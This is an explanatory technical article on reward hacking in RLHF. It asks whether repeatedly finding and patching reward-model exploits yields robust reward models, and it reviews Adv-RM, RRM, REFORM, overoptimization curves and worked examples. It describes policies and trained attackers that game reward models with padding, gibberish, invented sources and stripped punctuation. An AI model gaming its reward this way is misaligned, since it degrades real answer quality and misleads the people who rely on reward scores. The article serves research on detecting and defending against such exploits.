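# Does Repeated Adversarial Patching Make Reward Models Robust?

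## The patching loop and four meanings of convergence

A reward model is a neural network trained to give higher scores to text that people prefer. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then they train the language model (the "policy") to write answers that score well. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read everything the policy writes during training.

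The reward model gives some poor answers high scores, and training a policy on those scores is an efficient way to find these answers, called exploits. An obvious fix is to add an exploit to the reward model's training data as an example of a bad answer, retrain, and look for the next one. It is an open question whether many rounds of this produce a reward model that is hard to fool or just one with different exploits. The question is difficult partly because people who claim the process "converges" may mean any of four things.

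### Reward models, policies and overoptimization

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the judge preferred and the answer $y_l$ that the judge rejected. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of the observed choice depend on the gap between the two scores, and developers adjust the reward model $r$ to minimize

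$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The loss is also computed only on answers that are in the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. These took a lot of human labour but cover a tiny fraction of the summaries a language model could write, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score the rest. The paper's larger reward model had a bias toward longer summaries, for example. When people improved a summary by making it shorter,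 the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

To train the policy $\pi$, developers maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimize against the reward model, in which one draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for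 a thousand draws.

Overoptimization occurs when a policy is optimized so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first, then fell, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. For a Reddit post complaining about a replacement at work who spent the day watching Netflix, the overoptimized policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Posts about a broken fridge and about taking up gymnastics drew nearly the same words, including the misspelling, because this template scored well on almost any post.

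Human judgments are expensive, so most later work measures the effect against a gold reward, a trusted score that stands in for true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Under best-of-n sampling, gold reward followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted coefficients. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Under reinforcement learning the curve was $d(a - b\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more data made the fall gentler.

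A KL penalty can keep the policy from moving far enough to reach the reward model's exploits, but it doesn't remove them. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping the training early. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a set-up where a quarter of the labels were wrong. They could eliminate overoptimization with the penalty alone, but only by making it large enough to noticeably limit the policy's performance.

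More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the answers to a prompt as draws from a normal distribution and prove that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Doubling the KL divergence that a reward model can support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, and patching deliberately breaks that assumption, since every patch targets an error somebody has just found in the reward model. The hope is that comparisons targeted this way increase the gain faster than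 the formula predicts.

### The five steps

The patching loop runs as follows.

1. Search. An attacker (a person, an algorithm or a model trained for the job) looks for answers that the current reward model scores highly.
2. Confirm. A more trusted judge checks that the answer really is poor. The judge may be a person, a gold reward model or some cheaper substitute.
3. Label. The developers pair the exploit with a better answer to the same prompt and mark the exploit as rejected. This pair is the patch.
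4. Retrain. They fit the reward model again on the old comparisons plus the patches.
5. Search again, now against the retrained reward model.

The second step is easy to overlook, but it matters because a high-scoring answer is an exploit only if it doesn't deserve its score. A judge who shares the reward model's blind spot will miss the exploit.

Researchers run the loop in two versions, which differ in what searches for the reward model's errors. One uses an attacker solely to produce bad answers that score well, as Adv-RM does in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the same approach to single steps of reasoning rather than whole answers. The attacker corrupts a correct step and succeeds if the reward model still marks it as correct.

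The other version has no special attacker. Developers train a policy as usual, sample answers from it, have the judge compare them, retrain the reward model and train a policy again. This is iterated RLHF, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Confirming and labelling exploits happen in one step here, because the judge ranks every sampled pair and ranks the exploits low in the process.

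The two versions find different failures. A dedicated attacker can find failures that no ordinary policy would reach, and patching those may be wasted effort. An ordinary policy finds the failures it reaches during its own training, which are the ones that matter today, but a stronger policy or a weaker KL penalty would expose different ones.

### The 2016 proposal

The idea predates most of the technology. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of research problems, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "adversarial reward functions" among about a dozen preliminary ideas against reward hacking. They reasoned that the system in training is a potentially powerful agent looking for any way to get reward, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the system rates highly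 and a human rates low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes while another learns to detect them.

Amodei and colleagues proposed the scheme without building it. Bukharin and colleagues point out that relying on human annotators as they suggest would also be expensive and difficult. Amodei and colleagues give no stopping rule and no argument that the contest ends well. They do require the checking agent to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent seeking reward, but they don't explain the subtle sense. This omission matters because a checker weaker than the policy will stop finding exploits while the policy still has some to use. Elsewhere in the same list, they recommend ordinary adversarial training for learned reward functions and add that it can address only a subset of the possible hacks.

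### What "converges" can mean

In the weakest sense, convergence means that the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's attempts that earn a high score without deserving it, drops to about zero. This is the easiest sense to measure, and Bukharin and colleagues use it as their signal to stop. However, the rate applies only to one reward model and one attacker, and it can drop because the attacker is poor.

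Convergence can also mean that the reward model stops changing, so another round leaves its scores unchanged. This happens if the attacker finds no exploits, because there are then no new patches to train on. It can also happen while the attacker is still finding them, if the reward model is too small to fit the corrections.

Uniform accuracy is a much stronger condition. It requires the score to be within some small $\varepsilon$ of the gold reward on every possible answer, after subtracting the arbitrary constant. People usually take "robust" to mean this. No experiment can check it directly, since nobody can list all the answers.

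Developers mostly care about safe optimization, meaning that a policy trained on the reward model no longer loses gold reward. Uniform accuracy guarantees this up to a small slack. If training raises the average score, the average gold reward can drop by at most $2\varepsilon$, one $\varepsilon$ for the error at the start and one for the error at the end. Safe optimization doesn't guarantee uniform accuracy, because the reward model may be badly wrong about answers that the policy never writes. It is therefore relative to some amount of training, and a test of it should vary that amount. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a design of this kind, training policies on ordinary and on adversarially trained reward models at two strengths of the KL penalty.

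A toy case shows how much these claims can differ. It has one prompt with five possible answers, and an attacker that can copy and garble text but cannot make up a source. We assume, generously, that each patch corrects the answer it targets and changes nothing else.

| Answer | Gold reward | Score at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
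| Brief and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeats the prompt | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish in the middle | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cites an invented source | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The attacker finds the repeated prompt in the first round and the gibberish in the second. (Bukharin and colleagues found exploits of both kinds in widely used reward models.) In the third round, nothing the attacker can reach beats the careful answer, so the attacker's success rate is zero, no patches are added, and the reward model has stopped changing. But the largest error in the table is still 6, as it was at the start.

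Whether this hurts a policy depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model writes the careful answer half the time and invents a source once in a million. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy invents a source in fewer than one answer in a thousand. With $\beta = 0.1$, it invents one in almost every answer. The same reward model therefore passes a test of safe optimization at $\beta = 0.5$ and fails completely at $\beta = 0.1$, and we can't tell from the attacker's record of zero successes which will happen.

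Real attackers have gaps like this one. For example, Adv-RM looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it may miss a bad answer that all the reward models rate highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Robustness or displacement

There are two rival expectations about what many rounds of patching will do. The optimistic one, robustness, is that exploits come in families and each patch removes more of a family than the one exploit the attacker found, so fewer exploits remain over time. The other, displacement, is that closing one exploit leaves or creates another that scores about as well. Wolf and colleagues describe a similar choice for iterated RLHF and add a middle possibility, that retraining only delays exploitation.

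Replaying old exploits cannot show which expectation is right, because a retrained reward model will probably reject the answers it has just trained on in any case. The informative test is to train a new attacker from scratch against the newest reward model each round, with the same search budget and preferably of a different kind from the attacker that supplied the patches. If patching builds robustness, the attacker's success rate should fall each round, for example from 90% to 50%, 20% and 5% (all figures here are invented). If patching only displaces exploits, the rate should stay near its starting level, perhaps 90%, 86%, 91% and 88%, while the exploits themselves look different each time. If patching only postpones exploits, the rate should fall, then rise again once the attacker gets a larger budget.

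A flat success rate can also hide real progress. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* expects the attacker to learn to make subtler errors as the reward model gets better at detecting them. If the exploits were gibberish in round one but are only small slips by round five, the reward model has improved even though the attacker succeeds just as often. The success rate should therefore be reported with the gold reward lost in each successful exploit. Displacement in the full sense requires both to stay high.

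## How one negative example changes a reward model

Patching can make a reward model robust only if correcting one exploit also lowers the scores of similar exploits that nobody has found. Calculus gives the exact change a patch makes to each score in a simple reward model, and a useful approximation in a neural network.

Take a patch that pairs a better answer $y_w$ with an exploit $y_l$, and write $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for the gap between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so by the chain rule the gradient in the model's parameters $\theta$ is

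$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)\big].$$

Training moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, scales the update. It is 0.99 when the exploit leads by 5 points and 0.007 when the better answer leads by 5. A patch therefore has a large effect when the model is badly wrong and almost none when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

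The bracket sets the direction, and it affects answers outside the pair too. To a first approximation, the score of any other answer $z$ changes by

$$\delta r(z) \approx \eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\nabla_\theta r(z)\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)\big].$$

The score of $z$ falls with the exploit's score if both come from the same parameters, rises if $z$ resembles the better answer, and stays the same if $z$ has nothing in common with either.

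### A linear example

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its substance, length and number of bullet points, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Only substance matters for true quality. In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the list of features, so each patch adds to the weights $\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ times the difference between the two answers' feature lists, where the step size $\eta$ is 0.1.

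| Answer | Features | Score at start | After patching A | After patching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1, 0) | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.38 |
| Exploit A (padded) | (0.5, 8, 0) | 4.50 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Exploit B (bulleted) | (0.5, 1, 6) | 4.00 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Thorough | (2.5, 8, 0) | 6.50 | 1.90 | 2.19 |

The honest answer scores 2 points below exploit A, so $\sigma(-\Delta) = \sigma(2) = 0.88$. Their features differ by (1.5, −7, 0). The first patch adds 0.088 times that difference to the weights, which become about (1.13, −0.12, 0.5).

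Exploit A's score drops sharply, but exploit B loses only about half a point and still beats the honest answer by 3.45 to 2.15. Exploit B is as short as the honest answer and gets its score from bullet points, whose weight the first patch didn't change. It existed before the patch, but the patch made it the higher-scoring of the two exploits, so a policy trained on the patched model would drift toward bullet points instead of padding.

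The second patch pairs the honest answer with exploit B. The gap is −1.30, the factor is 0.79, and the weights become about (1.25, −0.12, 0.03), so neither exploit now outscores the honest answer. The loop ends here because the model has only two spurious features, and an attacker can now gain almost nothing from either. A short answer with as little substance as exploit B would need 67 bullet points to beat the honest one. A model with two hundred spurious features might need two hundred patches.

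The length weight has also overshot. It should be zero but is now negative, so the model penalises good long answers. The thorough answer in the last row has more substance than the honest one but still scores lower after both patches. Neither patch contained a good long answer. Exploit A was much longer than the answer it was paired with, and the update changes each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. A smaller step helps for a while. With $\eta = 0.05$, the first patch puts the honest answer ahead of exploit A and leaves the length weight at 0.19. But the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, and two more steps on the same pair push the weight below zero. The remedy is to train at the same time on comparisons in which the long answer is better.

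Something like this has happened to real reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a correct one padded to about 477. A reward model that ignores padding would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. The oldest of the five was at chance when the correct answer was unpadded and did much better when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for verbosity, did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring the shorter incorrect answer.

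Suppressing a feature too strongly lowers accuracy on cases where that feature was informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Bu and colleagues of two methods for suppressing length bias. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Similarly, a tightened test suite can reject correct programs.

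### Classes, instances and forgetting

Unlike the linear model in the example, a neural reward model has no single weight for length, and some of its billions of parameters respond to the wording of one particular answer. We can imitate this in the linear example by giving exploit A a fourth feature, a "fingerprint" with value 20 that no other answer shares. If we train on the first patch until the honest answer leads exploit A by 2 points, the fingerprint accounts for almost 90% of the correction, and the length weight only drops from 0.5 to 0.44. The reward model has memorised exploit A but still rewards padding, so a different padded answer with the same features except the fingerprint scores 4.0, against 2.5 for the honest one.

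A patch generalises to a class of exploits when the features they share dominate the update. If details specific to the one example dominate instead, the reward model memorises that example. Varied patches make generalisation more likely. Padded exploits differ in their details, but they all push the length weight in the same direction, so the correction to that weight accumulates. Fifty near-copies of one exploit would mostly reinforce the details specific to that exploit.

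Real reward models may depend on exact wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits, such as paraphrasing, typos and stray quotation marks, to a standard set of answer pairs. These edits should not change which answer is better, but leading reward models often changed their rankings, and in many cases their accuracy fell below chance. If changing a few words can reverse a ranking, a patch for one wording may not work on a paraphrase.

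But the same paper has evidence of generalisation. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, it also became more robust to kinds of edits it had not been trained on. On the hard chat questions, its accuracy loss fell by roughly half. The method was a consistency penalty, though, and did not train on discovered exploits.

The REFORM method in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, is closer to the patching loop. To make an exploit, it starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each word, it picks a likely continuation that the reward model scores highly. It also uses a well-behaved language model to write good answers that the reward model scores too low. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for only 5% of the training pairs, kept the answers that the reward model scored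 wrongly, and retrained from scratch on the original data plus these corrections. On one dataset, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the patched model on four edits not used to make the patches: padding, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words. On average it lost less accuracy than an ordinary reward model, though capitalisation was a slight exception. Accuracy on unedited answers dropped from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. So a modest number of corrections can protect against related failures with a small loss of accuracy on unedited answers. But the test edits came from a fixed list, and a new attacker aimed at the patched model might have found other failures. Pathmanathan and Huang say that generating every possible failure may be intractable, and they don't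 claim universal robustness.

A reward model may also represent some seemingly unrelated exploits in similar ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which exploits based on flattery and on verbosity occupied almost the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind also detected the other, and training a policy to use only one increased its use of both. So a patch against one might also help against the other.

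Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases by finding a single direction in a reward model's internal activations and deleting it. This worked for biases related to length and answer order and for a bias against hedged answers. It did not work well for biases toward flattery or the writing style of particular language models. The linear example is therefore a fair guide to the first three biases, but probably not to the last two, because no single weight or direction accounts for them.

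Later training can also undo a patch. In the linear model after both patches, a labeller might prefer the longer of two equally substantial answers, (2, 8, 0) over (2, 1, 0). One training step on this comparison raises the length weight from −0.12 to 0.37, and exploit A again scores higher than the honest answer, 3.58 to 2.87. Comparisons that favour length are common. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that the preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of a mixture of 700,000 comparisons. Developers can guard against this by keeping old patches in the training data. If the exploit regains its lead, the patch's factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ grows, and training on the patch lowers the exploit's score relative to the honest answer's.

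### Breaking the correlation in advance

Patching begins only after an attacker has found an exploit. The alternative is to change the training data so that the reward model never learns the spurious feature, or learns it less strongly.

Liu and colleagues give a causal argument for training on counterexamples. They separate quality, which depends on the prompt, from artifacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which are visible in the answer alone. If an artifact and quality always occur together in the data, a reward model that rewards the artifact fits the comparisons as well as one that rewards quality, and adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change that. A patch supplies a counterexample for one artifact. Their method, RRM, is meant to supply counterexamples for all artifacts at once by moving answers between prompts.

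The procedure labels pairs of answers by two rules. If one answer was written for the prompt and the other was borrowed from a different prompt, the one written for the prompt wins. If both are borrowed, the label is a tie. A long, bulleted answer that won on its own prompt therefore loses when it is borrowed and compared with an answer written for the new prompt. Its length and bullets are the same in both cases, so the reward model has to use the prompt to get both right.

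In the linear model, the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. If neither answer has any substance for the borrowed prompt, the only way to equalise the scores of many such pairs is to bring the weights on length and bullets to zero. The update then stops. This is an advantage over a patch, which would push the weights past zero. In practice, though, policies trained with and without ties performed about equally well.

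Each original comparison yields 14 new ones, but most are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million training examples. This filter resembles the search step of the patching loop, but it searches a prepared list of pairs and does so only once.

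Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of answer pairs, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect maths and code less. The effect on optimization was larger. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

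The RRM paper also tests a planted artifact, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which was added to a tenth of the preferred answers. When the same phrase was later put in front of random candidate answers, the ordinary reward model selected the marked ones more often than RRM did. This is good evidence that the method can remove an artifact without anyone having to identify it. But the answers it borrows from other questions are off topic, so the new pairs teach the model to reject irrelevant ones. The pairs include no on-topic answers that are subtly wrong, so an invented source that fits the question would pass.

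*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) partly fills this gap with Crome, a method that trains the reward model on synthetic edits. The model must respond to edits that change what makes an answer good and ignore edits that change only incidental features. Crome also doesn't require a list of the spurious features. The first kind of edit helps against overshooting, because it trains the model to keep rewarding real quality while it learns to disregard style.

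Another group of methods corrects specific, named biases. *CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that score single reasoning steps. It combines a direct penalty on length with a learned estimate of how much verbose phrasing inflates the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works on an already trained reward model and measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type separately. These corrections take little compute, but someone has to know which features to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier length fixes, and adds that methods such as Crome usually have no guarantee of removing the bias.

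Pathmanathan and Huang compared patching (REFORM) with advance augmentation (RRM) on the same two datasets. Under their four edits, REFORM lost less accuracy on average, and it used 46,790 training pairs to RRM's 340,296. The edits included misspellings and repetition. RRM shuffles answers between prompts, which does little to teach a model about either, so the test favored patching. The two approaches can also be combined, with augmentation removing common artifacts with little effort before the loop starts and the attacker then looking for the failures that augmentation missed.

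### When suppressing length makes something else worse

In the linear example, the second exploit still worked after the first patch. Optimization can also make an unpatched bias worse, because when a policy can no longer increase its reward by writing more, training pushes it toward other ways to do so. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced a case of it.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a fixed reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token of the answer. They used three strengths of penalty, including none, with four training runs for each. The strongest penalty had these effects:

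| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that cutting hedges both shortens an answer, which reduces the penalty, and makes it sound more confident, which reward models tend to score higher. They did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely on confidence for its reward. The experiment also used only one reward model and one policy, and the interval for the 41% figure is wide, from 29% to 52%. Flattery did not change significantly, so the penalty doesn't push the policy toward every available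 bias.

A reward model can look repaired on a benchmark but still be biased by length when it compares answers to the same prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend, which brings the overall correlation close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The average size of the correlation across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-n sampling compares. Three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On maths problems, the share of correct answers among one model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

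Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful fix from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the gold reward. In their proof, the reward model, the fix and the benchmark stay the same, and changing only the starting policy produces each of these outcomes. Telling them apart requires optimizing a policy against the repaired reward model and measuring both the policy's true quality and the biases that the fix did not target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this, and five showed true quality falling in at least one setting.

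The evidence on formatting is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Reward models do respond to format. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Correcting for length doesn't necessarily remove such a bias, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses a separate calibration for headers, lists and bold type. But Lamparth and colleagues only list formatting as a bias that might grow when length is suppressed, and they did not measure it. It is reasonable to expect that suppressing length leaves a formatting bias in place, but the idea that it strengthens the bias remains a conjecture.

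A reward model can improve overall despite local setbacks of this kind. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) studies classifiers trained on edits that should not change the label, such as replacing the background of an image. In his linear model, the lowest accuracy of any group of examples never falls as the edits cover more spurious features, although accuracy on individual groups can. Developers who track a single kind of exploit might therefore see it get worse while the worst case improves. The result depends on the edits being valid. In the noiseless version of the model, wrongly accepting a single edit can make the classifier ignore the feature that determines the label.

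## Experiments that attack and retrain reward models

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) ran rounds of attack and retraining on a simpler kind of scorer in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small language model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. A "sneaky" model earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "helpful" model earned reward for correct solutions that it accepted. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The problems had known answers, so exploits could be confirmed automatically. As Bukharin and colleagues point out, this confines the method to tasks with a rule-based check. Most of what reward models score has no such check, so patching a reward model automatically requires another way to identify bad answers that score highly.

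### The Adv-RM attacker

Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this purpose. Its attacker is a language model, initially Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. With both models' scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

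Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it.

The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12 in the experiments, which favors answers that the second model scores low. Suppose one answer scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model, while another scores 4 and 1. The gap is 3 in both cases, but only the first answer has a negative score. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker's reward would be 3 for either answer. With $\lambda = 10$, it is 21 for the first and −6 for the second. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate in a controlled test fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

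The method also assumes that answers on which the models disagree are bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward among the starting model's ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement is therefore a usable sign of low quality only when it is extreme.

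For this reason, Adv-RM filters the attacker's answers before using them as patches. An answer has to exceed the threshold, and its disagreement has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If disagreement were normally distributed, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the second test. Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a training pair, and the preferred half is an answer from the starting model that the target scores above average. Nobody checks the pairs, because the filter replaces the trusted judge in the loop's second step. The patches therefore take less work to produce, but some labels may be wrong.

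### Attacks on leading reward models

In the controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the targets were 8-billion-parameter models trained on its labels. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the target scored the answer above average and the gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. With four attempts per prompt, Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. They also trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal duration, and its answers met the same standard only 1.3% of the time. Many of the policy's answers were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore mostly found failures that ordinary training had not reached, even when continued for too long.

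They then attacked three of the top models on RewardBench. Here an attack succeeded if the target model ranked the attacker's answer higher but the judge ranked the other answer higher.

| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

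The human figures come from four annotators and 50 answers per method, so they are uncertain by several percentage points. The 24% figure is odd, and a developer who relied on Llama 405B to confirm these exploits would have discarded most of them. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may be fooled by the same answers as the reward model.

Each reward model had its own weakness. For example, the largest gave high scores to answers with no punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. Exploits found in one reward model are therefore unlikely to help much in patching another.

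Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain any of these three models. All their patching results come from reward models with 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model might need more or fewer rounds.

### Two rounds of patching

In each round, they added about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and trained the attacker again against that model. The attack succeeded less often each time, and they stopped after two rounds, when it no longer worked.

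The patched reward models were also better to train on. With real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the controlled setting, policies' peak gold reward rose only slightly. The gain came later in training, when policies trained on the ordinary reward model got worse and those trained on the patched one mostly held steady. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would have been hard to detect the effect of the patches from the benchmark alone.

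Policies did best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more lowered their final performance. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers are so similar that training on many of them causes overfitting. This fits the linear example, where the reward model mostly learns the quirks that near-copies of an exploit share. Policy performance also peaked at two rounds and gained little from further ones.

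By their figures, training an ordinary reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy on it takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round of patching requires training another attacker (192) and another reward model (32), which adds another 224. Two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, three times the ordinary amount. At the same rate, ten rounds would take eleven times the ordinary amount. The compute required may be one reason experiments with many rounds are hard to find.

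### What the stopping rule shows

Adv-RM stops when its own attack no longer works. Bukharin and colleagues retrain the attacker each round, which is a much harder test than replaying old exploits. But each new attacker is of the same kind, with the same objective and roughly the same budget, and it can fail in at least two ways while many exploits remain.

The more serious problem is that the reward formula steers the attacker away from bad answers that both reward models score highly. Suppose both models reward invented sources, and an answer citing one scores 3 from the target and 2.5 from the second model. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $3 - 10 \times 2.5 = -22$, so it learns to write something else. In the controlled experiment, the two reward models were trained on the same data in a different order, so they probably share any bias in that data. The loop removes the errors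 on which the models differ, and once those are gone the attack fails, however many shared errors remain.

The other is sampling error. Bukharin and colleagues evaluated attacks on 128 prompts. Even if every attack in a test of that size failed, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level). A rate that small still matters in reinforcement learning, because the policy writes a great many answers and training reinforces the rare ones that score well.

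The stopping rule supports only the weakest of the four meanings of convergence, that one attacker's success rate has dropped to about zero. The reward model has also stopped changing, but only because there are no new patches to train it on. Neither fact is evidence about whether the reward model is uniformly accurate.

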